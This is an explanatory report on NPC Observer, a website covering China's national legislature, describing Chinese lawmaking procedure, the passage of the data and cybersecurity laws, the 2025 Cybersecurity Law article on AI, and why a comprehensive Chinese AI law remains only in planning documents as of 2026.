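# NPC Observer: tracking China's legislature and its AI law plans

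## The website, its founder and how it explains Chinese lawmaking

NPC Observer is a free English-language website about China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). The NPC's nearly 3,000 delegates meet for about a week each March. Between those meetings, a smaller permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC), passes most national laws. It had 175 members at the start of the current term (2023–2028). The site reports on both bodies, explains how they work, translates their plans and gathers the texts of their bills. The site matters to people who follow Chinese policy on artificial intelligence because the legislature has already passed laws on data and cybersecurity, while a comprehensive AI law has so far appeared only in planning documents.

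Changhao Wei, who grew up in China and earned a law degree at Harvard, founded NPC Observer in October 2016 and runs it. In *About NPC Observer Monthly*, Wei promises "free, independent, and high-quality reporting, analysis, and original research". Wei began working at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center in 2021. In June 2023, Wei added a newsletter, NPC Observer Monthly, which recaps each month's events and leaves room for more casual or tentative writing. Neither the site nor the newsletter has a paywall. Readers can pay $5 a month to support the newsletter, but they get nothing extra.

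NPC Observer is a small operation. Taige Hu shares the byline on several pieces, and Harry Dai shares one in the newsletter's *NPC 2025* series. Outside scholars contribute occasionally. In *Year in Review*, Wei and Hu (2025) counted 35 posts on the main site in 2025, plus nine monthly recaps and six special issues of the newsletter. The main site drew almost 128,000 pageviews, about 350 a day, from just over 67,000 visitors in 177 jurisdictions. Traffic was roughly 10% lower than in 2024, but 2025 was still the site's second-best year so far. The United States was the largest source of traffic, followed by Hong Kong and mainland China.

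A Yale centre employed NPC Observer's founder, Changhao Wei, for about half of the site's life, so its description as "independent" needs explaining. Table.Briefings' *Changhao Wei* (2025), an interview in a German news outlet, describes the site as part of Wei's project at Yale. Wei does not define "independent", but the site is older than the job, and the word most naturally means that nobody outside the site decides what it publishes. The centre runs cooperative projects with Chinese scholars and, where it can, Chinese officials, on subjects that include data governance and AI regulation, which could give the site a reason to soften its criticism. Its published work shows little sign of this, and explicitly calls the full NPC a rubber stamp. The site did, however, depend on Wei's paid time.

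In May 2026, Wei (2026) told subscribers in *2025 Recording & Review Report* that the Yale fellowship would end in July and that the newsletter would become sporadic. Wei scrapped a planned triple issue and paused in-depth analyses and explainers, including a detailed breakdown of China's new environmental code. The main site would still cover legislative sessions, public consultations and major breaking news "at a minimum", but more slowly. It did so through at least June, when it previewed that month's NPCSC session and posted updates on the session's first and last days. For a time, NPC Observer's archive of work plans listed the NPCSC's 2026 legislative plan in Chinese without an English analysis, although every annual plan from 2020 to 2025 has one. Events after July are harder to establish, as public news of a new post for Wei or of the site's tenth anniversary in October 2026 is hard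 to find. As of early December, it remains uncertain how secure the site is.

### One session, from calendar to vote count

The site's coverage of the NPC's annual session in March 2026 shows the routine. NPC Observer (2026) first published its monthly calendar, which listed the 28 March deadline for commenting on pending bills, two revised laws taking effect on 1 March, and nine items the site expected on the session's agenda, including a draft environmental code and two draft laws. The site also guessed from a Beijing police notice about airspace safety that the session would close on 11 March. After the official schedule came out, a new post gave the correct date, 12 March.

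Before the vote, the site had published an explainer on the code and on each of the two drafts. On 12 March, the day the NPC adopted all three, Wei updated each post to match the final text, added a dated note at the top and archived the original version, so readers can still check what the site had written about the draft. A last post collected the session's official documents, earlier drafts of the main ones and the vote counts, listed in the order for, against, abstaining and not voting. It also noted that the NPC had not released several of the legislative reports.

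NPC Observer covers the NPCSC's sessions in a similar way. These usually fall near the end of every even-numbered month. The site publishes a preview, "NPCSC Session Watch", once the NPCSC's leadership group, the Council of Chairpersons, has set the dates and proposed an agenda, about a week before the session. For example, the Council met on 20 April 2026, as NPC Observer (2026) reported, for a session that opened on 27 April with eight bills to consider. If the legislature then publishes a draft for comment, the next calendar lists the deadline. NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar* (2025) for October, for instance, listed several bills with the same closing date, 11 October.

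NPC Observer collects all of this on its bill pages, each of which keeps a lasting record of a single law. These pages are probably the site's most useful feature for anyone who wants to follow one law over several years. The page on the law that governs NPC delegates gives the law's tier in the five-year plan, the annual plans that included it, the dates of its two NPCSC reviews and its final NPC review, the drafts, the official explanations and reports, the presidential order and the site's own coverage. Older bills stay on the page. The page for the Legislation Law, which regulates lawmaking, still shows that the NPC passed the 2015 amendment by 2,761 votes to 33, with 81 abstentions.

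Some documents are harder to obtain. In *"Invisible Legislators" at the Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature*, Wei and Hu (2025) describe how they obtained a set of official opinions on the constitutionality of draft laws, which the legislature had printed only in an expensive yearbook. They got copies from the Kyoto branch of Japan's National Diet Library, through a service on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, and passed the texts to a Chinese law professor, who published them in China on a social media account.

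NPC Observer is equally careful in translating the terms for changing a statute, which affect how one reads every plan and agenda. Chinese law has two forms of change. An amendment (修正) lists its changes article by article and keeps the law's original effective date. A revision (修订) replaces the whole text, takes a new effective date and generally changes more. The five-year plan uses a broader word (修改) that covers both, and NPC Observer (2023) translates it as "modification" unless other evidence, such as a published draft, shows which form the drafters intend. Using "amend" throughout would specify a form that the Chinese text leaves open.

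The distinction can also help predict a bill's scope. In June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, submitted a bill to change the Lawyers Law. The bill was labelled an "amendment", although the State Council's plan for the year had included a comprehensive "revision". From this difference, NPC Observer (2026) inferred before any draft was public that the bill was probably narrower.

### How a bill becomes law

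The constitution divides lawmaking between the NPC and the NPCSC. Only the full NPC can amend the constitution, and it also makes the "basic laws" on crime, civil matters and state institutions, according to China Daily's official account, *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026). The NPCSC makes all other laws, and between the March sessions it may change the NPC's laws if it respects their basic principles. NPC Observer's *FAQs* divide the NPCSC's process into four stages: planning, drafting, deliberation, and voting with promulgation.

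Planning starts with the Legislative Affairs Commission, the NPCSC's professional staff. It has more than 200 unelected employees, so it outnumbers the legislators it serves. The Commission collects proposals for laws, ranks them by urgency and readiness, and drafts a five-year legislative plan, which needs the approval of the Communist Party's central leadership. Every NPCSC since 1993 has had one. The current plan sorts its projects into three tiers:

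- Category I holds draft laws for which conditions are "relatively ripe" and which the drafters mean to submit within the term.
- Category II holds drafts that need prompt work, for submission once conditions ripen.
- Category III holds broad topics that still need research, including research into whether a law is necessary at all.

The site's two posts on the plan, both from September 2023, differ slightly on how binding it is. The translation introduces such plans as mere guidelines, while the analysis that followed (NPC Observer, 2023) places them between binding authority and recommendation, closer to the former. Both can be true because the NPCSC is free to depart from its plan but in practice tries to follow it, using annual plans to adjust.

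The NPCSC's annual legislative plans, which began in 2008, are more concrete. The Council of Chairpersons approves each one, normally in April. The 2026 plan has 15 bills for continued deliberation, 19 for a first review and a number of backup projects, which will most likely not come up for review that year. The State Council publishes its own annual legislative plan. A project can appear in the State Council's plan but not in the NPCSC's, a difference that is easy to miss in a headline about "China's legislative plan".

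Each project has a lead drafter, most often a State Council agency, one of the NPC's specialised committees or the Legislative Affairs Commission. Drafting can take years. The drafters consult ministries and private bodies, revise the draft and consult again. State Council agencies sometimes publish their drafts for comment before the legislature sees them. The finished bill then goes to the NPCSC, where the Council of Chairpersons decides whether and when to put it on an agenda. A revision of the bankruptcy law was once tentatively scheduled but dropped from the agenda at the last minute, and the site could not find out why.

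By default, the NPCSC reviews a bill at three sessions before it votes. At the first, a senior official from the drafting body usually explains the bill, and members discuss it in small groups. Between sessions, the Legislative Affairs Commission and the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee gather opinions and produce a new draft, with a report on the main changes. The cycle then repeats. Two reviews are enough if the parties have largely agreed. One is enough for an emergency, or for a narrow bill or partial amendment on which there is already basic agreement. A few very contentious bills need four or more. Bills that go through three reviews typically take 6 to 14 months from the first review. The average was about 10 months across 51 bills in the previous NPC's term. Most of that time passes between the first and second reviews, because internal rules require the drafters to settle the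 major issues by the second.

The public can comment during those gaps. The legislature now normally publishes a draft after a review and invites anyone to respond, though it can skip a round, as it did in 2025 with the second draft of a law on private business. Before each regular session, a spokesperson for the Legislative Affairs Commission announces how many people commented and gives a summary of their comments, which Wei and Hu call terse, "if not perfunctory". The legislature sometimes drops a provision after receiving comments. In 2023 a draft revision of the law on minor public-order offences would have punished clothing or speech "hurtful to the feelings of the Chinese people". The bill drew almost 126,000 comments within a month, and later drafts dropped the wording.

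The bill passes if more than half of all sitting NPCSC members vote for it. The President then signs an order to promulgate it, a formality since the President has no veto, and the full text appears by the next morning. A bill bound for the full NPC follows the same path, except that the NPC holds the final review and vote in March, after NPCSC reviews that usually begin in the second half of the previous year.

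The Communist Party is involved at every stage. Its leadership approves the five-year plan, and its views inform each redraft. The Council of Chairpersons consists of current or former senior officials of the Party and of the small parties allied with it. Under Xi Jinping, the Party has repeatedly stressed that the NPCSC must seek the leadership's instructions on major issues in lawmaking, and according to the site, the NPCSC is unlikely to deviate from them.

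### Delegate bills

Every March the Chinese press reports that delegates have proposed a law on this or that, and foreign coverage can make such a proposal sound like pending legislation. It almost never is. A delegate bill needs only a delegation or 30 delegates behind it. A bill from a government body must come with a draft text and an explanation, whereas for delegates a text is merely "ideal", and only about half of their bills have had one, according to NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024). The bills themselves are not public. (A delegate's "suggestion" is weaker still: it needs one signature and usually goes to a government agency.)

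In 45 years, only one delegate bill reached the agenda of the session that received it. It was a 1993 proposal about preparations for Hong Kong's handover, and was not technically a legislative bill. The rest go to the NPC's specialised committees, which ask the relevant ministries for their views and report to the NPCSC in October or December. These reports are useful because they often disclose how far a ministry has got with a draft. A 2023 delegate bill for an AI law went through this process.

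Delegate bills still have some effect. Xing Binwen, a law professor at Jilin University, studied 10,072 of them from 1983 to 2015 and found that they can get a topic onto the official plans, keep pressure on slow drafters and sometimes shape the text. In 2021, a bill on protecting black soil led a committee to draft and submit such a law within the year. But after a committee conceded in 2002 that the country needed a new household registration law, the project did not become a formal item in a five-year plan until 2023. Delegates introduced 226 bills in March 2026, down from a yearly average of 465 between 2013 and 2022. Wei thinks stricter screening before submission probably caused the drop.

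### Is the NPC a rubber stamp?

Introducing an interview with Wei in the magazine *The Diplomat*, Tiezzi (2023) noted that observers abroad often dismiss the NPC as a meaningless "rubber-stamp legislature" and pay more attention to the premier's report than to the legislature's own work.

Wei accepts the label for the full NPC, which has never voted down a bill, report, budget, plan or nomination, but not for the NPCSC. One bill, an amendment to the Highway Law, failed in the NPCSC for lack of a majority, and the NPCSC has shelved a bill indefinitely on four other occasions, most recently in 2017. These are very few cases for a body that passes most of the country's laws. Wei's better argument is that bills change before the vote, sometimes drastically, over months or years of review. The 2016 law on foreign non-governmental organisations, for example, was markedly milder than its earlier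 drafts.

It is unclear how much credit the legislature deserves for this. A changed draft shows that somebody objected, but the objection may have come from a ministry, a provincial government or the Party leadership. For the 2016 law, the site gives only a likely cause, heated debate behind the scenes. *The Economist* wrote in 2012 that the NPCSC often pushed back against the Party leadership by insisting on revisions, but the site now doubts that this still holds. Dissenting votes have also become rarer. Under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, approval of the top court's and prosecutors' reports once fell to around 80%, which is very low by Chinese standards. In 2021, the NPC's decision to overhaul Hong Kong's elections passed with a single abstention. Wei, who told Table.Briefings that the Party "ultimately controls everything", attributes the change partly to the selection of delegates for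 political loyalty.

So "rubber stamp" fairly describes the votes but not the drafting. The result of the final vote is nearly always known in advance, so people can learn little from it about what a Chinese law will require. They can learn much more from whether the bill gets onto an agenda and how it changes between its first and last drafts.

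## Data and cybersecurity laws followed from plan to passage

Three statutes form the core of Chinese law on networks and data. According to *China Issues Second Draft of Data Security Law*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 deals mainly with the security of networks and the content on them, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers information about individuals, and the Data Security Law, also of 2021, covers the governance of data security more widely. In October 2025 the NPCSC amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI. NPC Observer keeps a bill page for each law, so readers can compare what the legislature planned with what it did.

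### The two data laws of 2021

The Data Security Law applies to data whether or not it concerns an identifiable person. It sorts data into classes and sets stricter rules for "important data". It also has rules on data markets and on the data that government bodies collect, according to the *Translation* of the first draft by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese digital policy. The Personal Information Protection Law governs how companies and state bodies may collect, use and pass on information about people. They generally need the person's consent or another legal ground, and they need official approval before giving such information to foreign law enforcement agencies.

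Both data laws were in Category I of the previous five-year plan, which the NPCSC released in September 2018. *NPC Releases Five-Year Legislation Plan*, a summary from USITO, an office that represents US technology companies in China, counts 116 projects in the plan and highlights eight from Category I. The State Council was responsible for six of the eight. The Standing Committee was responsible for the two data laws, so it did not have to wait for the State Council to submit drafts.

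NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* names the Legislative Affairs Commission as the principal drafter. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* adds a second drafter, the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and puts a hammer and sickle beside its name. According to the same page, the privacy law was first listed in Category II of the legislature's plan for the term that began in 2008, more than a decade before it passed. It was missing from the next plan and returned in Category I in 2018.

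The Data Security Law drew little attention when it had its first review at a session on 28–30 June 2020. The NPCSC had called the session only a week after the previous one, and NPC Observer correctly concluded that the purpose was to pass the Hong Kong National Security Law quickly.

When the draft Data Security Law came out for comment, NPC Observer republished the Chinese text, and DigiChina used that copy for its English translation. By then the original had disappeared from the legislature's website. On 3 July the site noted that the deadline for comments had moved from 31 July to 16 August. WilmerHale's *China Publishes Draft Data Security Law* (2020), a law firm's summary, says the legislature published the 51-article draft on 3 July. The legislature may have taken the page down and put it back with a later deadline.

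The NPCSC first reviewed the Personal Information Protection Law on 13–17 October 2020. The comment period ran from 21 October to 19 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Consultation closes on the first draft of the Personal Information Protection Law*. The NPCSC's annual plan for 2021 listed both this bill and the Data Security Law, as NPC Observer's *NPC Standing Committee Releases 2021 Legislative Plan* (2021) reported, and both had their second review on 26–29 April. The legislature released the new drafts on 29 April and took comments until 28 May, according to Covington's *China Released Updated Draft Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law* (2021).

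In its preview of the April session, NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2021) predicted that the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law would each need at least one more round of review, probably later that year. The Data Security Law came back on 7 June, ten days after comments closed, passed on 10 June and took effect on 1 September. The Personal Information Protection Law returned on 17 August for what the site's July preview had called its third and "most likely final" review, passed on 20 August and took effect on 1 November. Companies therefore had less than three months to prepare for each law after it passed.

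Readers had to consult other sources for most of what changed between drafts. The US government's International Trade Administration, in *China Laws on Data Security and Personal Information Protection*, found no major structural change in the second drafts. The Data Security Law gained heavier penalties, including for violations involving data exports, and the privacy bill no longer required consent for processing information that was already public. DigiChina's *China's Draft Privacy Law Adds Platform Self-Governance, Solidifies CAC's Role* noted that the privacy bill also added provisions on how online platforms should govern themselves and gave a firmer role to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The privacy bill's third draft addressed companies that use personal data for advertising without consent, according to a spokesperson's briefing reported by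 the state broadcaster CGTN (2021). It also had more protection for children's data and sections on data portability, which lets people move their data from one service to another, according to *Draft PIPL submitted for deliberation* (2021), a note from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

NPC Observer deliberately left most coverage of data and cybersecurity laws to others. When the Data Security Law passed, NPC Observer said in *NPCSC Grants Broader Legislative Powers to Shanghai & Hainan* (2021) that it would "steer clear" of that law and a new law against foreign sanctions because both were already getting worldwide attention.

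The same post did highlight a provision in the draft privacy bill that would let procuratorates, China's state prosecutors, sue organisations whose unlawful handling of personal information harmed large numbers of people. It noted that the NPCSC had recently given prosecutors similar powers in laws on minors, workplace safety and military personnel. A privacy lawyer reading only the privacy bill could easily have missed that pattern, which the site is well placed to spot because it covers every bill.

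NPC Observer's page for each bill links to three English versions of the final law: the NPC's own, DigiChina's and one from China Law Translate, a website for translations of Chinese law. NPC Observer did not translate either law itself. On the privacy law's page, it also recommends DigiChina's topic guide, and DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* links back to NPC Observer's entry.

### Amending the Cybersecurity Law

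The NPCSC passed the Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, before the two data laws and about a month after NPC Observer launched. The vote was 154 to none with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The law took effect in June 2017 and stayed unchanged for more than eight years.

The five-year plan of September 2023 lists the change to the Cybersecurity Law as project 79, the last numbered item in Category I, and assigns it to the Council of Chairpersons. NPC Observer translated the planned change as a "modification", which left its form open, and the drafters chose an amendment.

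Work on the amendment had begun before the plan came out. The regulator took comments on a first draft from 12 to 29 September 2022 and on a second from 28 March to 27 April 2025. (The bill page credits these drafts to the Party's cyberspace office and most other accounts credit the CAC, but both names refer to the same organisation.) *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, says the drafters mainly wanted to make the older statute consistent with the two newer laws on data and personal information, which had gone beyond it.

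Geopolitechs also writes that the amendment entered the NPC's annual legislative plan in March 2025. But the bill page shows it was already in the 2024 plan, so it missed its first annual target.

The NPCSC took up the bill on 8 September 2025, at a session with 18 bills on its agenda. *China mulls amendment to cybersecurity law to strengthen legal responsibilities* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, described a draft about penalties that would set different levels of liability for different violations and bring the law into line with the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the general law on administrative penalties. The public could comment from 12 September to 11 October. The legislature received 162 opinions, according to China Daily's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), far fewer than the public-order bill drew in 2023.

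The second review opened on 24 October, and the NPCSC adopted the amendment on 28 October. It came into force on 1 January 2026. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) sets out the changes that matter most to companies:

- The maximum fine for operators of critical information infrastructure that neglect their security duties rises from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The top rate applies when the consequences are especially grave, such as the loss of the infrastructure's main functions.
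- For other network operators, the maximum rises from 100,000 to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) when the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak.
- Foreign organisations and individuals become liable for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. The old law covered only harm to critical infrastructure. If the consequences are grave, the authorities may also impose sanctions, such as freezing assets.

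### The new article on AI

Most foreign interest in the amendment centred on the new Article 20, which is about AI. It covers five things:

- The state supports basic theoretical research on AI and the development of algorithms and other key technologies.
- It promotes the building of infrastructure, including training data and computing power.
- It improves ethical norms for AI.
- It strengthens the monitoring and assessment of risks, along with safety regulation.
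- It encourages the use of AI and other new technologies to protect networks.

The evidence indicates that the drafters added this article between the two reviews. Xinhua's report on the September draft does not mention AI. That omission alone is weak evidence, because state-media reports condense an official explanation that is itself selective, as NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch Extra* (2025) warned about other bills at the same session. But on 23 October, the day before the second review, Wang Xiang, a spokesperson for the Legislative Affairs Commission, presented a changed draft to the press. CGTN (2025) reported that it "adds new provisions" on the safe and sound development of AI. *Rationale behind Cybersecurity Law revision*, a summary of Wang's remarks by the consultancy China Policy, also links the changes to the first review and the feedback that followed.

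The public had very little time to react to the AI article. The comment period had closed on 11 October, Wang announced the AI provisions on 23 October, and they became law on 28 October. People may have suggested similar provisions in September, but they had no official draft of the article to comment on.

Wang said the amendment was meant to address new challenges that AI creates online and to promote the technology's "healthy and orderly development" (Cao, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*, 2025). Wang also pointed to China's progress in AI and other strategic technologies since the law took effect (China Daily, *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight*, 2025). These general reasons explain why a cybersecurity law might mention AI, but not why the subject came up only after the first review or who asked for it.

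The state is the subject of every clause in Article 20, and the article creates no duties for companies. It does not require a developer to test a model, register it, label its output or report an accident. The higher fines are for breaches of cybersecurity obligations in the law's other articles. The headline about strengthening "AI oversight" is accurate only as a description of the state's intentions.

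The article on AI could still matter in practice, because it gives regulators a statutory basis to cite when they write binding rules on AI risks or ethics, and it makes both promoting and controlling AI official aims. Companies that run AI services must also comply with the rest of the law, so one that operates a network and leaks a large amount of user data faces the same higher fines as any other operator. For such a company, the new penalties probably matter more at first than the AI article.

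Wei (2025), in *October 2025*, called Article 20 "the first statutory provision on AI governance". That description is reasonable if "governance" includes instructions to the government itself, but it did not mean that China had a statute regulating AI developers. A comprehensive AI law remained a separate project.

Wei gave the amendment only a short paragraph, which referred readers to an analysis by the business publication China Briefing and to a comparison chart that Wei had prepared in Chinese. Most of the issue covered new laws on neighbourhood committees. Wei's general policy is now not to write about drafts, which helps explain why the site did not follow the late addition of the AI article more closely. Readers can still reconstruct what happened from the bill page, which links to the drafts from both reviews, charts comparing the versions, and the official reports on the changes.

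However, these materials and the page's only version of the amended law are in Chinese. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published a full English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*.

### How long the three laws took

The two data laws took about as long from first review to adoption as the average bill in the previous NPC's term. The Cybersecurity Law amendment took only 50 days. It changed part of an existing law, and the regulator had already consulted the public on it twice. The whole process took more than three years from the regulator's first draft in September 2022.

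The wait before the first review varied less. After the five-year plan listed them in Category I, the Data Security Law took roughly 22 months to reach the NPCSC, the Personal Information Protection Law 25 and the Cybersecurity Law amendment 24. These intervals don't reliably predict the wait for other bills, since all three projects succeeded.

| | Data Security Law | Personal Information Protection Law | Cybersecurity Law amendment |
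|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in Category I | September 2018 | September 2018 | September 2023 |
| First review began | 28 June 2020 | 13 October 2020 | 8 September 2025 |
| Second review began | 26 April 2021 | 26 April 2021 | 24 October 2025 |
| Third review began | 7 June 2021 | 17 August 2021 | none |
| Adopted | 10 June 2021 | 20 August 2021 | 28 October 2025 |
| In force | 1 September 2021 | 1 November 2021 | 1 January 2026 |
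| First review to adoption | 347 days | 311 days | 50 days |

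## The AI law in China's legislative plans

AI legislation has been in China's official plans since 2018, but as of early December 2026 the country has no comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news outlet, confirmed in November that China had no single national statute on AI. The government has not published a draft or set a date for sending one to the NPCSC. The wording of the plans has changed almost every year, and the State Council has usually promised more than the NPCSC.

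### The five-year plans of 2018 and 2023

The 2018 five-year plan listed AI among the broad topics in Category III, the tier for subjects that still need research. In 2023 the NPCSC moved five of those topics up. Four became titled projects: a law on territorial planning in Category I, and laws on industry associations, social credit and the rights of overseas Chinese in Category II. NPC Observer's analysis shows that AI, the fifth, was the only one that did not get a title.

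The 2023 plan has 130 numbered projects, 79 in Category I and 51 in Category II, and none of them is an AI law. AI appears in an unnumbered paragraph at the end of Category I. This paragraph, which NPC Observer translated in full, allows for any laws or decisions the NPCSC needs in order to carry out the Party leadership's plans in areas including defence, national security, regional development, foreign-related law and "the healthy development of artificial intelligence".

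The paragraph covers making, modifying, repealing and interpreting laws, as well as decisions that are not laws. The NPCSC could therefore act on AI without considering a comprehensive statute, for example by adding an article to an existing law, as it did with the Cybersecurity Law in 2025.

NPC Observer thought the legislature would give an AI law the same priority as any other Category I project, but that the paragraph's wording did not guarantee the legislature would consider one. This reading still seems right. A later newsletter, *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2024 Legislative Proposals* (Wei, 2025), summarises a committee report that apparently ranked the entry lower, as a "research project", the term the newsletter also uses for Category III topics such as climate change. The plan's text clearly puts the AI paragraph in Category I, although "research" may fairly describe the work officials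 were doing.

### How often planned laws reach the legislature

NPC Observer calculated that in the two previous terms, the legislature reviewed on average about 75% of Category I projects and 25% of Category II projects. Some of the reviewed bills did not pass. At the end of the term that began in 2018, 17 Category I projects (24.6%) and 33 Category II projects (70.2%) were still unfinished.

The 75% review rate applies to numbered projects, each of which has a title and a body responsible for drafting or submitting it. The AI entry has neither, so the rate is not the chance that an AI law will be reviewed by 2028. It is also unclear what would complete the AI entry, since the Cybersecurity Law's article on AI arguably already completes it. NPC Observer gives no percentage for unlisted projects and Category III topics, and says only that the legislature took up "a handful".

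Unnumbered items sometimes become law. The 2018 plan had a similar paragraph, and the legislature later passed a fair number of bills in two of the areas it named, defence and national security. The law on Antarctic activities is a more recent example. It lost its place among the numbered projects in 2023, but *Update on Legislative Proposals Introduced by NPC Delegates in 2023* (Wei, 2024) reported that an NPC committee then hinted that it still fell under the plan's wording on foreign-related law. The NPCSC adopted the law on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

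Unlike the AI law, however, the Antarctic law already had a finished draft from the committee when the 2023 plan came out, so the missing number mattered little.

### The annual plans and work reports

Besides its annual plan, the NPCSC previews its year in a work report to the full NPC each March. These are the main entries on AI since 2023 in the work reports and in both bodies' annual plans, with the five-year plan included for comparison:

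| Year | Document | Entry on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | State Council's annual plan | A draft AI Law, which the State Council would prepare to submit to the NPCSC |
| 2023 | NPCSC's annual plan | No AI law |
| 2023 | NPCSC's five-year plan | "The healthy development of artificial intelligence", in the paragraph closing Category I |
| 2024 | State Council's annual plan | A draft AI Law, again for preparation |
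| 2024 | NPCSC's annual plan | The healthy development of AI, as a backup project |
| 2025 | NPCSC's March work report | "Intensify research on legislation in emerging sectors such as artificial intelligence" |
| 2025 | State Council's annual plan | Legislative work on the healthy development of AI, with no named law |
| 2026 | NPCSC's March work report | "Strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors" |
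| 2026 | State Council's annual plan | "Accelerate comprehensive legislation" on AI |

The State Council was the first to take up an AI law. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) reports that the council "quietly announced" its intention to work on one a few months after ChatGPT appeared. At the end of 2023, State Council agencies were still doing preliminary research on questions such as privacy and liability for harm, although the phrase "draft AI Law" in that year's plan could suggest that a text already existed.

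The NPCSC's 2023 plan scheduled 35 projects for review and listed 25 more as backups, according to NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023). AI was not among them. The committee that handles science bills hoped an AI law could enter an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe". The 2024 plan listed AI as a backup project, so the NPCSC did not expect to review a bill that year.

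In 2025 the State Council stopped naming a draft AI law. It may still have intended a comprehensive statute, but its new wording would also have fitted a set of narrower rules. The NPCSC showed no more urgency in its work report that March. *Chinese Legislature's Preliminary Agenda for 2025* (Wei, 2025) counts 34 bills named in the report for that year. The report mentioned AI only after these bills, in a sentence about research that also covered the digital economy, big data, autonomous driving, aerospace and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and similar aircraft.

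The two bodies differed more clearly in 2026. In his 9 March *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, NPCSC chairman Zhao (2026) named more than 30 laws that the legislature would make or revise, and again put AI in a separate sentence on research. The named laws included the one on overseas Chinese, which had left Category III at the same time as AI.

The State Council's plan for 2026, released on 11 May, was more ambitious. The council promised to "improve the governance of artificial intelligence, accelerate comprehensive legislation", as translated by techieray (2026) in the AI regulation newsletter *Ctrl+AI+Reg*. It also promised faster work on rules for data, computing power, algorithms and major uses of AI, according to *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex. The word "comprehensive" matters because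 the 2025 wording had left open whether the government still wanted one broad law. Unlike the plans of 2023 and 2024, however, the 2026 plan did not name a draft law.

The NPCSC released its own plan on the same day. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) highlighted bills on road traffic, teachers, social assistance, healthcare, childcare, state-owned assets, finance, public-interest litigation and cross-border corruption, but none on AI.

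These documents are consistent. The State Council can speed up drafting while the NPCSC, which has not received a bill, can only study the subject. So a headline such as "China to accelerate AI law" can be true in a year when the legislature does not plan to vote on one.

### What happened to the delegates' AI bills

NPC delegates have proposed an AI law repeatedly, and the site's yearly reviews of delegate bills cover the committees' answers.

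In 2023, Fang Lan and other delegates proposed a law that would protect human rights, regulate AI ethics and promote international cooperation. The science committee replied that the agencies had begun preliminary research, and promised to urge them to draft faster. In 2024, Fang Yan and other delegates proposed a law with more emphasis on protecting state secrets and preventing espionage that uses AI. The committee disclosed that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the work and had produced a "framework draft".

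The framework draft is the most concrete sign of progress in any of the site's reviews, but it is hard to know how much progress it represents. It could be a nearly complete set of chapters or little more than a table of contents. The committee did not publish it or say when a full draft would follow.

The next review, Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (February 2026), left out recurring proposals on which the committees had provided "no meaningful updates", and gave the AI law as an example. This reflects what the committees disclosed at the end of 2025, and the ministry may have kept drafting without telling the public.

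Delegate bills also led some reports in June 2025 to say mistakenly that the NPC had "proposed" an AI law. The proposal came from delegates, not from the NPC as an institution. *The Case of Dwindling NPC Delegate Bills* (Wei, 2025) reported that delegates introduced 269 bills that March. In early April the NPCSC published the bills' titles, lead sponsors and numbers of sponsors, but not their contents. About half of the bills, 134, asked for new laws, but being listed did not mean that the legislature would take a bill up.

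Readers could have checked the headline against the official plans, which showed that the State Council had just stopped naming a draft AI law and that the NPCSC had put AI under research. The reports were also wrong about the direction of events, since the government's commitment to a single law had become vaguer that spring.

### Why the law is taking so long

Chinese officials have said little in public about the delay. One of the few to comment, NPCSC member Xu Anbiao, told Global Times (2026) in March that AI legislation was a new challenge for China and a difficult problem for the whole world, and that lawmakers needed to balance regulating and protecting. These comments are consistent with almost any explanation for the delay.

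The best-supported explanation is that the authorities prefer to start with narrow rules. Rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and later bills have dealt with AI one use at a time, which makes a comprehensive law a little less urgent. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). In July 2026 the internet regulator published a draft law on cyberbullying that covers abuse using AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026).

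Officials defend this approach in general terms. At a press conference in May 2026, the vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, described "small-incision" lawmaking, or short laws on specific problems, as a way to respond quickly (Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*). Wu was talking about government lawmaking as a whole, and also promised faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a state-run magazine, presents local AI legislation as exploratory work for national rules on AI safety. If the central government shares this view, some of the delay is deliberate.

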